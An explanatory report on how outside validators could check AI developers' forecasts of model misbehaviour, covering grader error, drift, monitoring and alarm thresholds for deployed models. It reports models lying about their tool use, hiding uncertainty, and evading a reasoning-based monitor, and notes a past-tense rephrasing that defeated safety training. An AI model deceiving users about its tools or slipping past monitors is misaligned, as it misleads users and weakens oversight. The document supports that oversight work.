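Outside researchers can't replay private chats, but they can replay public ones such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants shared their chats in exchange for free use of ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real traffic.

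Predictions from WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. The predictions are accurate enough to detect a tenfold error in a developer's published rate, but too imprecise to determine whether claim A's rate is 4 or 6 per 100,000.

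Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But some behaviours depend on what the model was thinking. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader who can't see the model's reasoning can't easily tell that it hid its doubts.

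Public chats are a poor guide to how agents behave. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work, including lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found multiplicative errors about 37 times as large as for the others. A validator could therefore use WildChat to check a forecast about harassment, but WildChat would be nearly useless for checking claim A.

The post also compares 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to judge their replies. Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking, but OpenAI also made o3, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

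Outsiders know how accurate WildChat is only because OpenAI compared it with private data. They can't assume it works equally well for another developer's models, especially since its conversations came from ChatGPT models. Other developers could publish the same comparison without releasing any conversations.

### What was not independent

OpenAI made every choice that could affect the result, as well as checking its own forecasts. The table sets out the main ones.

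| Choice | What OpenAI did | What a validator would hold or redo |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Used chats from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Left out temporary chats, business accounts, chats with attached files, coding agents and use through the API, the service for software developers | Get the volume of each excluded group, and draw a fresh random sample from the rest |
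| Behaviours | Tracked 20 of its own choosing | Add others before release, and search the real traffic for unlisted ones |
| Graders | Used its own model and its own instructions | Hold the frozen instructions and model version, then regrade a sample with people and with another company's model |
| Forecasts | Revised them after release | Hold dated copies and score every version |
| Simulation software | Changed it between models | Keep a working copy, so that old forecasts can still be scored |
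| Outcomes | Extracted and analysed them itself | Run the frozen graders on real traffic before the developer sees the results |

The excluded traffic matters because people probably use business accounts and coding agents for different work from ordinary chats. The validator could run its graders on the developer's own computers and take away only the counts and the flagged conversations that people need to read.

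The revision of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows why a validator should hold dated copies. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the public had been using GPT-5.4 for more than a month. They say that none of them looked at the outcomes until the next day, but readers have only their word for this. If that is true, the revised forecasts were blind, though still made after release.

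The original forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative (P = 0.64 against assuming no change, and 0.13 against the challenging prompts), but the revised forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (P = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in their inputs, and correcting them weakened that result to P = 0.047. They concede that the result no longer counts as confirmation.

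The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions, especially since the corrections made their own method look worse. But a company could have published only the middle version. OpenAI's announcement in June described the GPT-5.4 predictions simply as pre-registered.

OpenAI has not yet checked its forecast for GPT-5.5 against the model's behaviour after release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, before counting the effect of other safeguards. In July, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly validate its GPT-5.5 estimates because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. It promised to make such validation a priority for future system cards.

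The new forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the figure for GPT-5.5. The new simulation showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in measurement. Improving the simulation was sensible, but if a developer replaces its method with every release, nobody can build up a record of how well any method predicts. A validator with a working copy of the old software could have scored the GPT-5.5 forecast while OpenAI switched to the improved simulation.

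### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All these rates are based on what a grader flagged, and graders make mistakes. When a behaviour is rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms can determine whether a claim appears to hold. For example, Claim A, about the invented Model X, allows at most 5 deceptive conversations per 100,000. If a validator starts with 200,000 conversations and the automated grader flags 36 of them, the rate is 18 per 100,000, and the claim appears to have failed badly.

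Two properties of the grader determine what the 36 flags mean. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real cases that it flags, here 80%. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of innocent conversations that it leaves alone. If p is the true rate and q is the share of conversations flagged, then q consists of the real cases that the grader catches plus the innocent conversations that it flags by mistake:

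q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q is 36 / 200,000, or 0.00018. With a specificity of 99.99%, p is 0.00008 / 0.7999, or 10 per 100,000. With a specificity of 99.985%, p is 0.00003 / 0.79985, or about 3.8 per 100,000.

| | Specificity 99.99% | Specificity 99.985% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms in 200,000 | 20 | 30 |
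| Real cases among the 36 flags | 16 | 6 |
| Real cases, including those the grader missed | 20 | 7.5 |
| Corrected rate per 100,000 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Claim A (at most 5) | Fails | Holds |

The two graders differ by only five false alarms per 100,000 conversations, but the difference reverses the verdict. To tell them apart reliably, the validator would need to test the grader on nearly 300,000 conversations already known not to contain the behaviour. Having people reread the 36 flagged conversations is far easier. If they confirm 16, the validator divides by 0.8 to allow for missed cases and gets 20 real ones, or 10 per 100,000. If they confirm six, the estimate is 3.8 per 100,000. The validator no longer needs to know the grader's specificity, because the readers have removed the false alarms.

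Chance still matters with so few cases. If the true rate were exactly 5 per 100,000, there would be less than a 1% chance that readers would confirm 16 or more cases, so 16 would be strong evidence against the claim. There would be about a 31% chance that they would confirm six or fewer. Six cases would therefore be consistent with the claim, but the validator should wait for the full million conversations specified in the register before calling the claim supported.

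On OpenAI's challenging prompts, GPT-5.5 got a safety score of 0.868 for hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. When staff reread the flagged responses, they found that the low score was a false alarm caused by requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. Validators should check good scores in the same way, because correcting only the bad ones would bias the results in the model's favour.

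Rereading flagged conversations can't reveal the cases that a grader missed. If the grader's sensitivity were 50% instead of 80%, six confirmed cases would imply 12 actual cases, or 6 per 100,000, and the claim would fail. Searching unflagged conversations at random is impractical when perhaps one in 50,000 contains a missed case, so the validator has to test the grader on known examples. Developers may have few of these. OpenAI tested one of its monitors on 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour, and it caught them 97.6% of the time over repeated runs. Even a perfect record on 21 independent examples would be compatible with a true sensitivity of 87%. The monitor also caught only 69% of borderline cases.

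A monitor's sensitivity can also differ between models. In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehaviour 73 times and Astra 34 times, or 53% fewer. It detected misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, the models would have misbehaved about equally often. Nothing suggests that the gap is that wide, and Astra also did better in tests based on its actions. But a validator should measure the monitor's sensitivity on each model separately before accepting the 53% difference.

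Using the same grader before and after release does not remove the problem either, because false alarms in both measurements can make a poor forecast look accurate. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the forecast would have been 5 with perfect grading, too low by a factor of 2. If the grader catches 80% of cases and adds 15 false alarms per 100,000 both times, the developer will compare a forecast of 19 with an outcome of 23, which differ by a factor of only 1.2.

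### Outcomes that nobody sees

An evaluation often prevents the validator from observing the outcome. If a developer withholds a model because it scored badly, nobody learns what the model would have done after release. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they reject, because they can't observe whether those applicants would have repaid.

Releasing only the version that scores better makes a developer's record misleading, even if its test is unbiased. Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave 10 times per 100,000 conversations, but the test estimates 7 for one and 14 for the other. The developer releases the version that scored 7 and later observes a rate of 10. Its record then includes the forecast that was too low but not the one that was too high. A validator who studies only released models will conclude that the test is too optimistic, even though its errors went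 in both directions.

A restricted release also hides outcomes. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to a limited set of trusted organisations. Before that release, OpenAI switched off its filters for dangerous biological requests so that SecureBio could probe the model more deeply. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the model as highly capable on all the biological benchmarks used. If none of the trusted organisations misused the model, that would not show that the scores were wrong. OpenAI chose those organisations because they were unlikely to misuse the model, and they used it with the filters on.

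A working safeguard can make a correct prediction look false. Suppose a test run without safeguards predicts 50 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. After release, the model produces 50, as predicted, but a filter blocks 45 of them and users see five. Someone who compares the prediction with what users see will conclude that the test exaggerated the danger tenfold, and might argue for removing the filter.

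To avoid this mistake, the developer should register one prediction for what the model produces and another for what reaches the user. It should also log what the filter blocks so that the validator can check both predictions. In the example, the validator would confirm 50 harmful answers before the filter and five after it. The system must let the model finish its answer before blocking it, or at least record the request so that the validator can replay it without the filter. The validator should count people as well as requests, because one person may rephrase a refused question ten times and another may give up after the first refusal.

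Developers also change models in response to forecasts of bad behaviour. If OpenAI's audit found a new behaviour before release and its engineers trained the model to stop, the original forecast would turn out wrong because it had prompted the fix. The developer should mark that forecast as applying to the earlier version and make a new one for the released version.

Deployment simulation can help with withheld models, because a developer can generate a model's replies to old conversations without showing those replies to anyone. A validator could then check whether a version that scored badly on the usual tests also misbehaves in realistic conversations. This would test predictions about the model's replies, but not about what people would have done with them. The developer should mark predictions about real-world harm as untested, however long the model has been in restricted use without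 incident.

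## Why an evaluation loses predictive power

A forecast can match outcomes one month and miss them badly the next, even if nobody made a mistake. The cause is drift, which is any change after a test that makes its predictions less accurate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The effect depends on what changed and on the kind of claim. With better tools, a model may be able to do something it was said to be incapable of, while new users can change how often a model misbehaves even if the model stays the same.

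### A different version of the model

Developers often keep training a model after they send it to testers, and they can update it after release without changing its name. Any finding about the old version can therefore overstate or understate the new version's behavior. GPT-5.4, for example, lied about tools more often than GPT-5.2 but asked for needless confirmation less often. OpenAI's data showed that rates also move between releases. Claims about capability usually understate what the new version can do, because developers train models to do more.

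Two tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), show how much a result can depend on the version tested. The main exercise, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps per attempt. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development, completed it in 6 of 10.

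According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the weaker version of the model was an early internal checkpoint, and the stronger one was the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, the day it announced the model. The doubled success rate therefore reflects a difference between these two versions and doesn't show that the model improved after release. AISI's first result described a version the partners never used, so it was already out of date on the day of the announcement.

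Ten attempts with each version are also too few to show that the newer one was better at this exercise. If both had the same true success rate, the nine successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, P = 0.37). AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

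Epoch AI has better evidence that the versions differed. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, on which the released version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). The gap between the versions is probable but not certain, because these intervals overlap and the index includes AISI's exercises.

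Small samples are much more useful for testing a claim that a model cannot do something. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A single success would have been enough to refute the claim that the released model cannot complete the exercise. The result still doesn't prove that the early checkpoint lacked the ability, because if it failed all ten of ten attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%.

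### The same model with better tools and more computing power

A model can become more capable in practice without further training if someone writes better software for running it as an agent, connects it to new tools, or lets it work for longer. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including using more computing power to produce each answer.

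AISI normally limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that this limit understates what recent models can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too. A developer relying on the limited result could have claimed that GPT-5.5 was unreliable at that task, and a customer using more tokens could have shown that the claim was wrong.

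This problem extends beyond cybersecurity. In July, AISI reported that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do. It had run frontier models on tasks that also included mathematics and healthcare. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, and newer models gained the most, so an old budget becomes less adequate with each new model.

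The size of the error is partly predictable. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on the two simulated attacks, performance rose with the logarithm of computing power and showed no plateau. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore added about the same amount. Suppose the invented Model X follows this pattern on the 12-step exercise in claim B:

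average steps completed = 8 + 2 × log₁₀(c)

Here c is the computing power available, as a multiple of what $1,000 bought at release. At release, c is 1 and the average is 8 steps. If prices fall tenfold, the same $1,000 buys ten times the computing power, and the average rises to 10 steps. The model would probably complete every step in some attempts, as Mythos Preview did in three attempts while averaging 22 of 32 steps. Claim B would then be false, even though the model, the exercise and the dollar budget had not changed.

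Extending tools to more conversations can also change how often a model misbehaves. In the earlier example, a model misreports its tool use in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, and only one conversation in ten has tools. If the developer extended tools to half of all conversations, the overall rate would rise to 25 per 100,000, while the rate in conversations with tools would stay at 50 per 100,000. A developer that had registered the rate for conversations with tools would still have a valid claim.

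Changes outside the model can also make a test overstate the danger. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and real targets may become harder to attack while the simulation stays the same. Epoch AI counted the serious software vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that extra spending on finding vulnerabilities may explain much of the rise. Whatever the cause, once an organisation repairs a flaw, an attack that depends on it stops working.

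A similar change could affect Claim C, about biological weapons, because the claim compares Model X with the help people could get elsewhere. If a rival releases an equally capable model, Model X adds less to the risk than before. Its answers are no safer, though, so a validator should not let a developer describe the change as an improvement in safety.

### Weaker safeguards

Attackers keep looking for ways around a safeguard after the testers have stopped. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, for example, could defeat safety training that had passed earlier tests. Unless the developer keeps repairing its safeguards, a claim that they block dangerous requests will tend to become too optimistic. A developer can also suddenly make that claim too optimistic by loosening a filter that annoys legitimate users.

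A small drop in a safeguard's success rate matters most when the safeguard is very good. Suppose a model produces 50 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, and a filter blocks 99% of them. Users see 0.5 per 100,000. If the filter's success rate falls to 98%, users see 1 per 100,000. The harm has doubled, though the loss of one percentage point looks trivial to someone who tracks the filter's success rate.

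Tests of what the model can do with its safeguards off remain valid when the safeguards change. If a new attack defeats a filter, the validator can discard the claim that the filter works and still use these tests to estimate how bad the consequences might be.

### Tests that leak into training

A test loses predictive power when its questions and answers enter the training data of later models. Suppose a model can solve 40% of tasks of a certain kind without having seen them before, and 20 of the 50 tasks in a test have leaked into its training data. It solves all 20 from memory and 12 of the other 30, for a score of 64%. A validator who repeats the test will get 64% again, because the model has still memorised the leaked answers.

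Leakage can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. In a test of dangerous skills, it makes the model look more dangerous, so the developer may restrict it needlessly. In a test of refusals, a model may have learned to refuse the exact wording of the test while still answering the same request in other words. The developer will then think the model is safer than it is. Leaks in refusal tests are therefore more serious, and a developer under commercial pressure has less reason to look for them.

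*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical model with a comparable weakness. The model predicted hip fractures from X-rays and seemed fairly accurate. But when researchers compared patients who were similar in age and other respects, and whose X-rays were taken with the same kind of scanner under similar hospital procedures, it did little better than guessing. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from details of how the hospital took the images. In both cases, a good score depends on something that will be missing when the tool is used on new cases.

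### Different users

Even if the model, its tools, its safeguards and the test all stay the same, the people using the model may change. Suppose Model X lies about tools in 2 of every 100,000 everyday conversations and in 12 of every 100,000 conversations about research. At release, 5% of conversations are about research, so the average is 2.5 per 100,000, as claim A predicts. A few months later, more researchers are using the model, and 40% of conversations are about research. The average is now 6 per 100,000, which exceeds claim A's limit of 5. If the share of everyday conversations had grown instead, the average would have fallen, and the developer might have presented this as an improvement in the model.

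This kind of drift does not affect capability claims, because the model can still do what it could do before, but it can weaken claims about how much a model helps people. People get better at using AI, so a trial of novices in 2025 may understate what novices could achieve with the same model a year later. Attackers also share methods, and a technique that took one expert weeks to find may take the next person minutes to copy.

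### When the base rate moves

A shift in users can also change what an alarm means. The base rate is how common something is before anyone runs a test for it. Suppose an automated grader catches 80% of conversations in which someone seeks help with a crime, and correctly passes 99.9% of innocent ones. In the terms used earlier, its sensitivity (Se) is 0.8 and its specificity (Sp) is 0.999. If the base rate is p, then

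share of alarms that are true = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The table shows what happens in a million conversations when the base rate rises tenfold and the grader stays the same. All the figures are invented.

| | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 80 | 800 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 999 |
| All alarms | 1,080 | 1,799 |
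| Share of alarms that are true | 7% | 44% |

Misuse has risen tenfold, but the number of alarms has risen by only about two-thirds, because false alarms made up most of the original total and their number has hardly changed. Someone watching only the number of alarms would badly underestimate the rise in misuse. Applying the old share of true alarms, 7 per cent, to the new total of 1,799 would still give an estimate of only about 130 true alarms, when there are 800.

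If misuse instead fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the grader would seem much worse, with 93% of its alarms false rather than 56%. A developer might then replace a grader that had not deteriorated. Validators can avoid both mistakes by having people read a sample of the alarms from each period.

### Hospital models in new places and later years

Medicine provides much better evidence of drift than AI does, because hospitals have used risk predictions for decades and can count patient outcomes. It also helps to distinguish failure in a new place from decay over time in the same place, which are easy to confuse.

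Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, developed a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and validated the model on 405,000 hospital encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

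In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a study that tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. The model's AUC was only 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, not because the model moved to a new hospital. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

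Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, provide a better test of whether performance depends on where a model is used. They applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The AUC of Epic's original model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems. Decay over time alone cannot explain this spread, since all four systems collected their data between 2023 and 2025. The spread is almost as wide as the gap between Epic's best figure and Michigan's, so differences between hospitals could have produced most of that gap.

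Epic's second version did better, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, after each health system had tuned it on its own past patients. But the systems still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37.

The study also shows that validators can't work out how reliable alerts will be from the base rate alone. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest rate of sepsis, which would by itself have made its alerts the least reliable. But 20% of its alerts were true, compared with 13% in Michigan, because the model raised far fewer false alarms at MetroHealth. The table's arithmetic is correct only if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and a change of population can alter both.

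The clearest evidence of decay over time comes from *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017). Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay, and tested each one on admissions over the next nine years. The models remained about as good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but their calibration got worse because all seven increasingly overestimated the risk.

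A large part of the reason was the base rate, the share of patients with a kidney injury, which fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter at the end, even if it had been perfectly calibrated at the start. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the two machine-learning models, a random forest and a neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports the same combination of stable ranking and worsening calibration in models that predict death within 30 days of admission.

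EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the prediction had gone from 1.4 to 2.7 times the true rate. Surgeons may have accepted riskier patients because care was improving, which would have raised the predictions while the death rate fell. EuroSCORE still ranked patients well by risk, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

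### Which results last longer

The hospital studies suggest that a model's ranking of patients stays accurate longer than its estimates of absolute risk. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than ranking to changes of both time and place. The evidence is strong for changes over time, since the kidney and heart surgery models kept their ability to rank patients for about a decade. The evidence is weaker for changes of place. In a study of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in outside data. About a third of that fall was because the outside patients were more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

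Frontier evaluations give less reason for confidence. In the comparison with medicine, the evaluation corresponds to the hospital model and the AI models to the patients. Kidney patients in 2012 were much like those in 2003, but AI models change a great deal within a year. Their ranking may also depend on the token budget, since newer models gain more from extra computing power. A model that ranks second at 2.5 million tokens could rank first at 100 million. OpenAI's researchers used old public conversations to produce rankings of misbehaviour, which were only modestly better than guesses, though that single result may not apply to rankings of dangerous capabilities.

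A finding that a model can do something stays valid longer than any ranking. If a validator documents that a given version of Model X completed the exercise in claim B, no later discovery about tools or users can make that untrue, although the danger may fall as targets improve their defences. A documented failure stays valid for much less time, because it holds only until someone succeeds by trying harder or spending more.

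Forecasts of the pace of progress have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and by May two new models had substantially exceeded even that trend. In a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the November rate and 5.9 at the February rate. A developer that had used the November estimate to set an expiry date for a claim such as B would have set it too late.

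## Monitoring a released model and deciding when to test again

Drift can make a sound evaluation misleading within weeks, but nobody can repeat a full evaluation every week. Validators therefore need checks small enough to run all the time, and a rule for deciding when the results justify another full evaluation.

There is no standard way to monitor a released model or decide when to test it again. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, surveys the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, and describes best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Claim A, about deceiving users over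 tools, falls mainly under functionality, which covers whether a system still works as intended. Claim B, about a cyber exercise, is closest to security, which includes misuse. Their open questions include who should monitor systems and how often.

### Four checks, from cheap to expensive

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining continuous automated checks with reviews after major changes and periodic deep assessments. A validator can do this for a released model in four steps.

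The validator needs to confirm which model is running, because a developer can update a model without renaming it. With the developer's help, this is simple. At the time of the evaluation, the validator records a cryptographic hash of the file containing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It also records the standing instructions, tools, filters and other settings, since the same weights can behave differently under different settings. Later, it hashes the file that the servers have loaded and compares the two hashes. The validator needs access to the servers for this, because a developer could hash the old file while running a new one.

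An outsider can compare behaviour instead, if someone saved a sample of the evaluated version's answers. The best prompts are ones the model answers inconsistently, because even a small change to the model may affect how often it gives each answer. Suppose the evaluated version said yes to a borderline question in 120 of 200 attempts, and the public version says yes in 90 of 200. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur only about 3 times in 1,000. This shows that something changed, though it could be the model's instructions rather than its weights. A match is weaker evidence, because the model may have changed in ways these prompts don't reveal. The service may also send different users to different versions, so the validator should use several ordinary accounts at different times.

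The validator keeps perhaps 200 short tasks secret and reruns them every week or month under the same conditions. Because the tasks stay the same, the validator can compare results task by task, which reveals much smaller changes than comparing total scores. Suppose a model's score rises from 120 to 130 out of 200. If the two scores came from different sets of tasks, the rise could easily be due to chance. But if the tasks are the same, and the model now solves 12 it used to fail and fails only 2 it used to solve, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

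Test tasks are hard to keep secret because the developer's logs record every prompt. The validator needs either a contract that keeps the tasks out of training data or several equivalent sets of tasks that it can retire one at a time. Before each switch, it should run the old and new sets together once. Otherwise, it won't know whether a change in score came from the model or the tasks.

The validator can also sample production traffic. As with the outcomes of deployment simulation, its grader can run on the developer's computers and release only counts and flagged conversations. To prevent the developer from choosing which conversations are graded, the validator can first require a hash of a list of the week's conversation IDs. After receiving the hash, the validator supplies a random number that determines which conversations the grader reads. The developer could still leave conversations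 off the list, so the validator should compare the list's length with an independent record, such as billing data.

The validator repeats the full evaluation on a fixed schedule or when a trigger occurs, whichever comes first. The evaluation includes fresh elicitation, expert probing and, where the claim depends on them, trials with people.

| Step | What an outsider can do through the public interface | What needs the developer |
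|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compare answers with a saved sample | Hash the weights and inspect the settings on the servers |
| Secret tests | Run them on the public version | Run them with safeguards off, and keep them out of training data |
| Production traffic | Almost nothing, beyond studying chats that users have shared | Draw the sample, run the grader and read flagged conversations |
| Full evaluation | Test the public version with the outsider's own tools | Provide versions without safeguards, raw reasoning and internal models |

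### Setting an alarm: the Basel test

Validators have to decide how many bad results should raise an alarm. Banking supervisors faced this problem with models that estimate how much a bank could lose in a day's trading. A bank's model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, so 250 trading days (about a year) should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

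In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, sorted the possible counts into zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Supervisor's response | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | None | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | Higher capital requirement, rising with the count, unless the bank can explain the exceptions | 11% | 53% |
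| Red | 10 or more | Presume that the model is wrong | About 1 in 4,000 | 3% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays there about 44% of the time. No boundary would remove both errors, since lowering it would catch more bad models but also flag more good ones. The Committee therefore made the response proportionate to the evidence, so a bank with five exceptions has to explain them but doesn't have to abandon its model.

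The explanation matters because exceptions have different causes. A bank may have entered its positions wrongly, underestimated the risk or simply had bad luck. Similarly, if a model makes several false statements about its tools in one week, the cause could be a change in the model or an outage that made searches fail silently. An alarm should start an investigation, and the response should depend on the cause.

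### A weekly alarm for claim A

The test of claim A in the register uses a million conversations over 90 days, or about 78,000 a week. If the validator waited for all of them, users might be deceived for three months before anyone noticed. The validator can get an earlier warning by checking 20,000 conversations each week.

Claim A allows at most 5 cases per 100,000, which is one case a week in a sample of this size. If cases occur independently and m is the expected weekly number, the chance of finding four or more is

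chance of alarm = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

With m = 1, the chance of an alarm is 1.9% a week, so a model exactly at the limit sets off a false alarm about once a year. If the rate doubles, m is 2 and the chance is 14.3%, so the validator notices after seven weeks on average. These figures assume that the grader detects every case. The register's grader detects 80%, so the validator would have to check 25,000 conversations a week to get the same results.

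| Alarm at | False alarms a year, at the limit | Average time to notice a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cases | 4.2 | 3 weeks |
| 4 cases | 1.0 | 7 weeks |
| 5 cases | 0.2 | 19 weeks |

A larger sample lets the validator detect a change sooner without more false alarms. With 80,000 conversations a week and an alarm set at nine cases, false alarms would still come about once a year, but the validator would notice a doubled rate in about two and a half weeks.

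The alarm is set for the limit, not the forecast of 2.5 per 100,000. If the true rate were 5 per 100,000 instead of 2.5, the claim would still hold, and the alarm would take about a year to sound. A developer could therefore badly misjudge its model without setting off the alarm. The validator needs the full million conversations to check the forecast.

### Many behaviours and slow changes

A validator who monitors 20 behaviours in this way, each exactly at its limit, would get about 20 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in any week would be about 32%. Staff who find that most alarms are false may start ignoring them.

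The standard statistical remedy is to raise the threshold for each alarm. To keep the total near one false alarm a year, the validator would have to set the threshold at six cases of a behaviour in a week. The validator would then take 60 weeks on average to notice a doubled rate, long after claim A had expired.

A follow-up sample works better. The validator keeps the alarm at four cases but responds to each alarm by grading 100,000 fresh conversations, and treats the problem as confirmed only if it finds nine or more cases. If the rate is at the limit, the follow-up finds that many about 7% of the time, so false alarms fall from 20 a year to one or two. If the rate has doubled, the follow-up confirms the problem about two-thirds of the time, and the weekly checks continue in case it misses it.

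A weekly alarm also discards information, since three cases in each of several consecutive weeks would never set it off. A cumulative chart keeps a running total instead:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's cases − 1.5)

The 1.5 lies between the one case expected at the limit and the two expected if the rate has doubled. The total therefore tends to return to zero when the model is within its limit and to climb when it isn't. Suppose the validator sounds the alarm when the total reaches 3. Weekly counts of 3, 2 and 3 would give totals of 1.5, 2 and 3.5, so the alarm would sound in the third week even though no week had four cases. False alarms would still come about once a year, but the validator would notice a doubled rate after 5.7 weeks on average instead of 7. The gain is modest but requires no extra data.

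### Triggers for claims A and B

Some triggers come from these alarms, and others from changes that make the old evidence less relevant. The developer and validator should agree on the triggers before release. A list for the invented Model X might look like this.

| Claim | Trigger | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Four cases in a week, or a cumulative total of 3 | Grade 100,000 fresh conversations |
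| A | Research makes up more than 20% of conversations | Measure the rate separately for research and everyday use |
| A | A change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards | Treat the claim as lapsed and make a new forecast |
| A | The grader finds fewer than 70% of known cases | Repair the grader and regrade the saved conversations |
| B | Someone documents a completed attack within the budget | Reproduce it |
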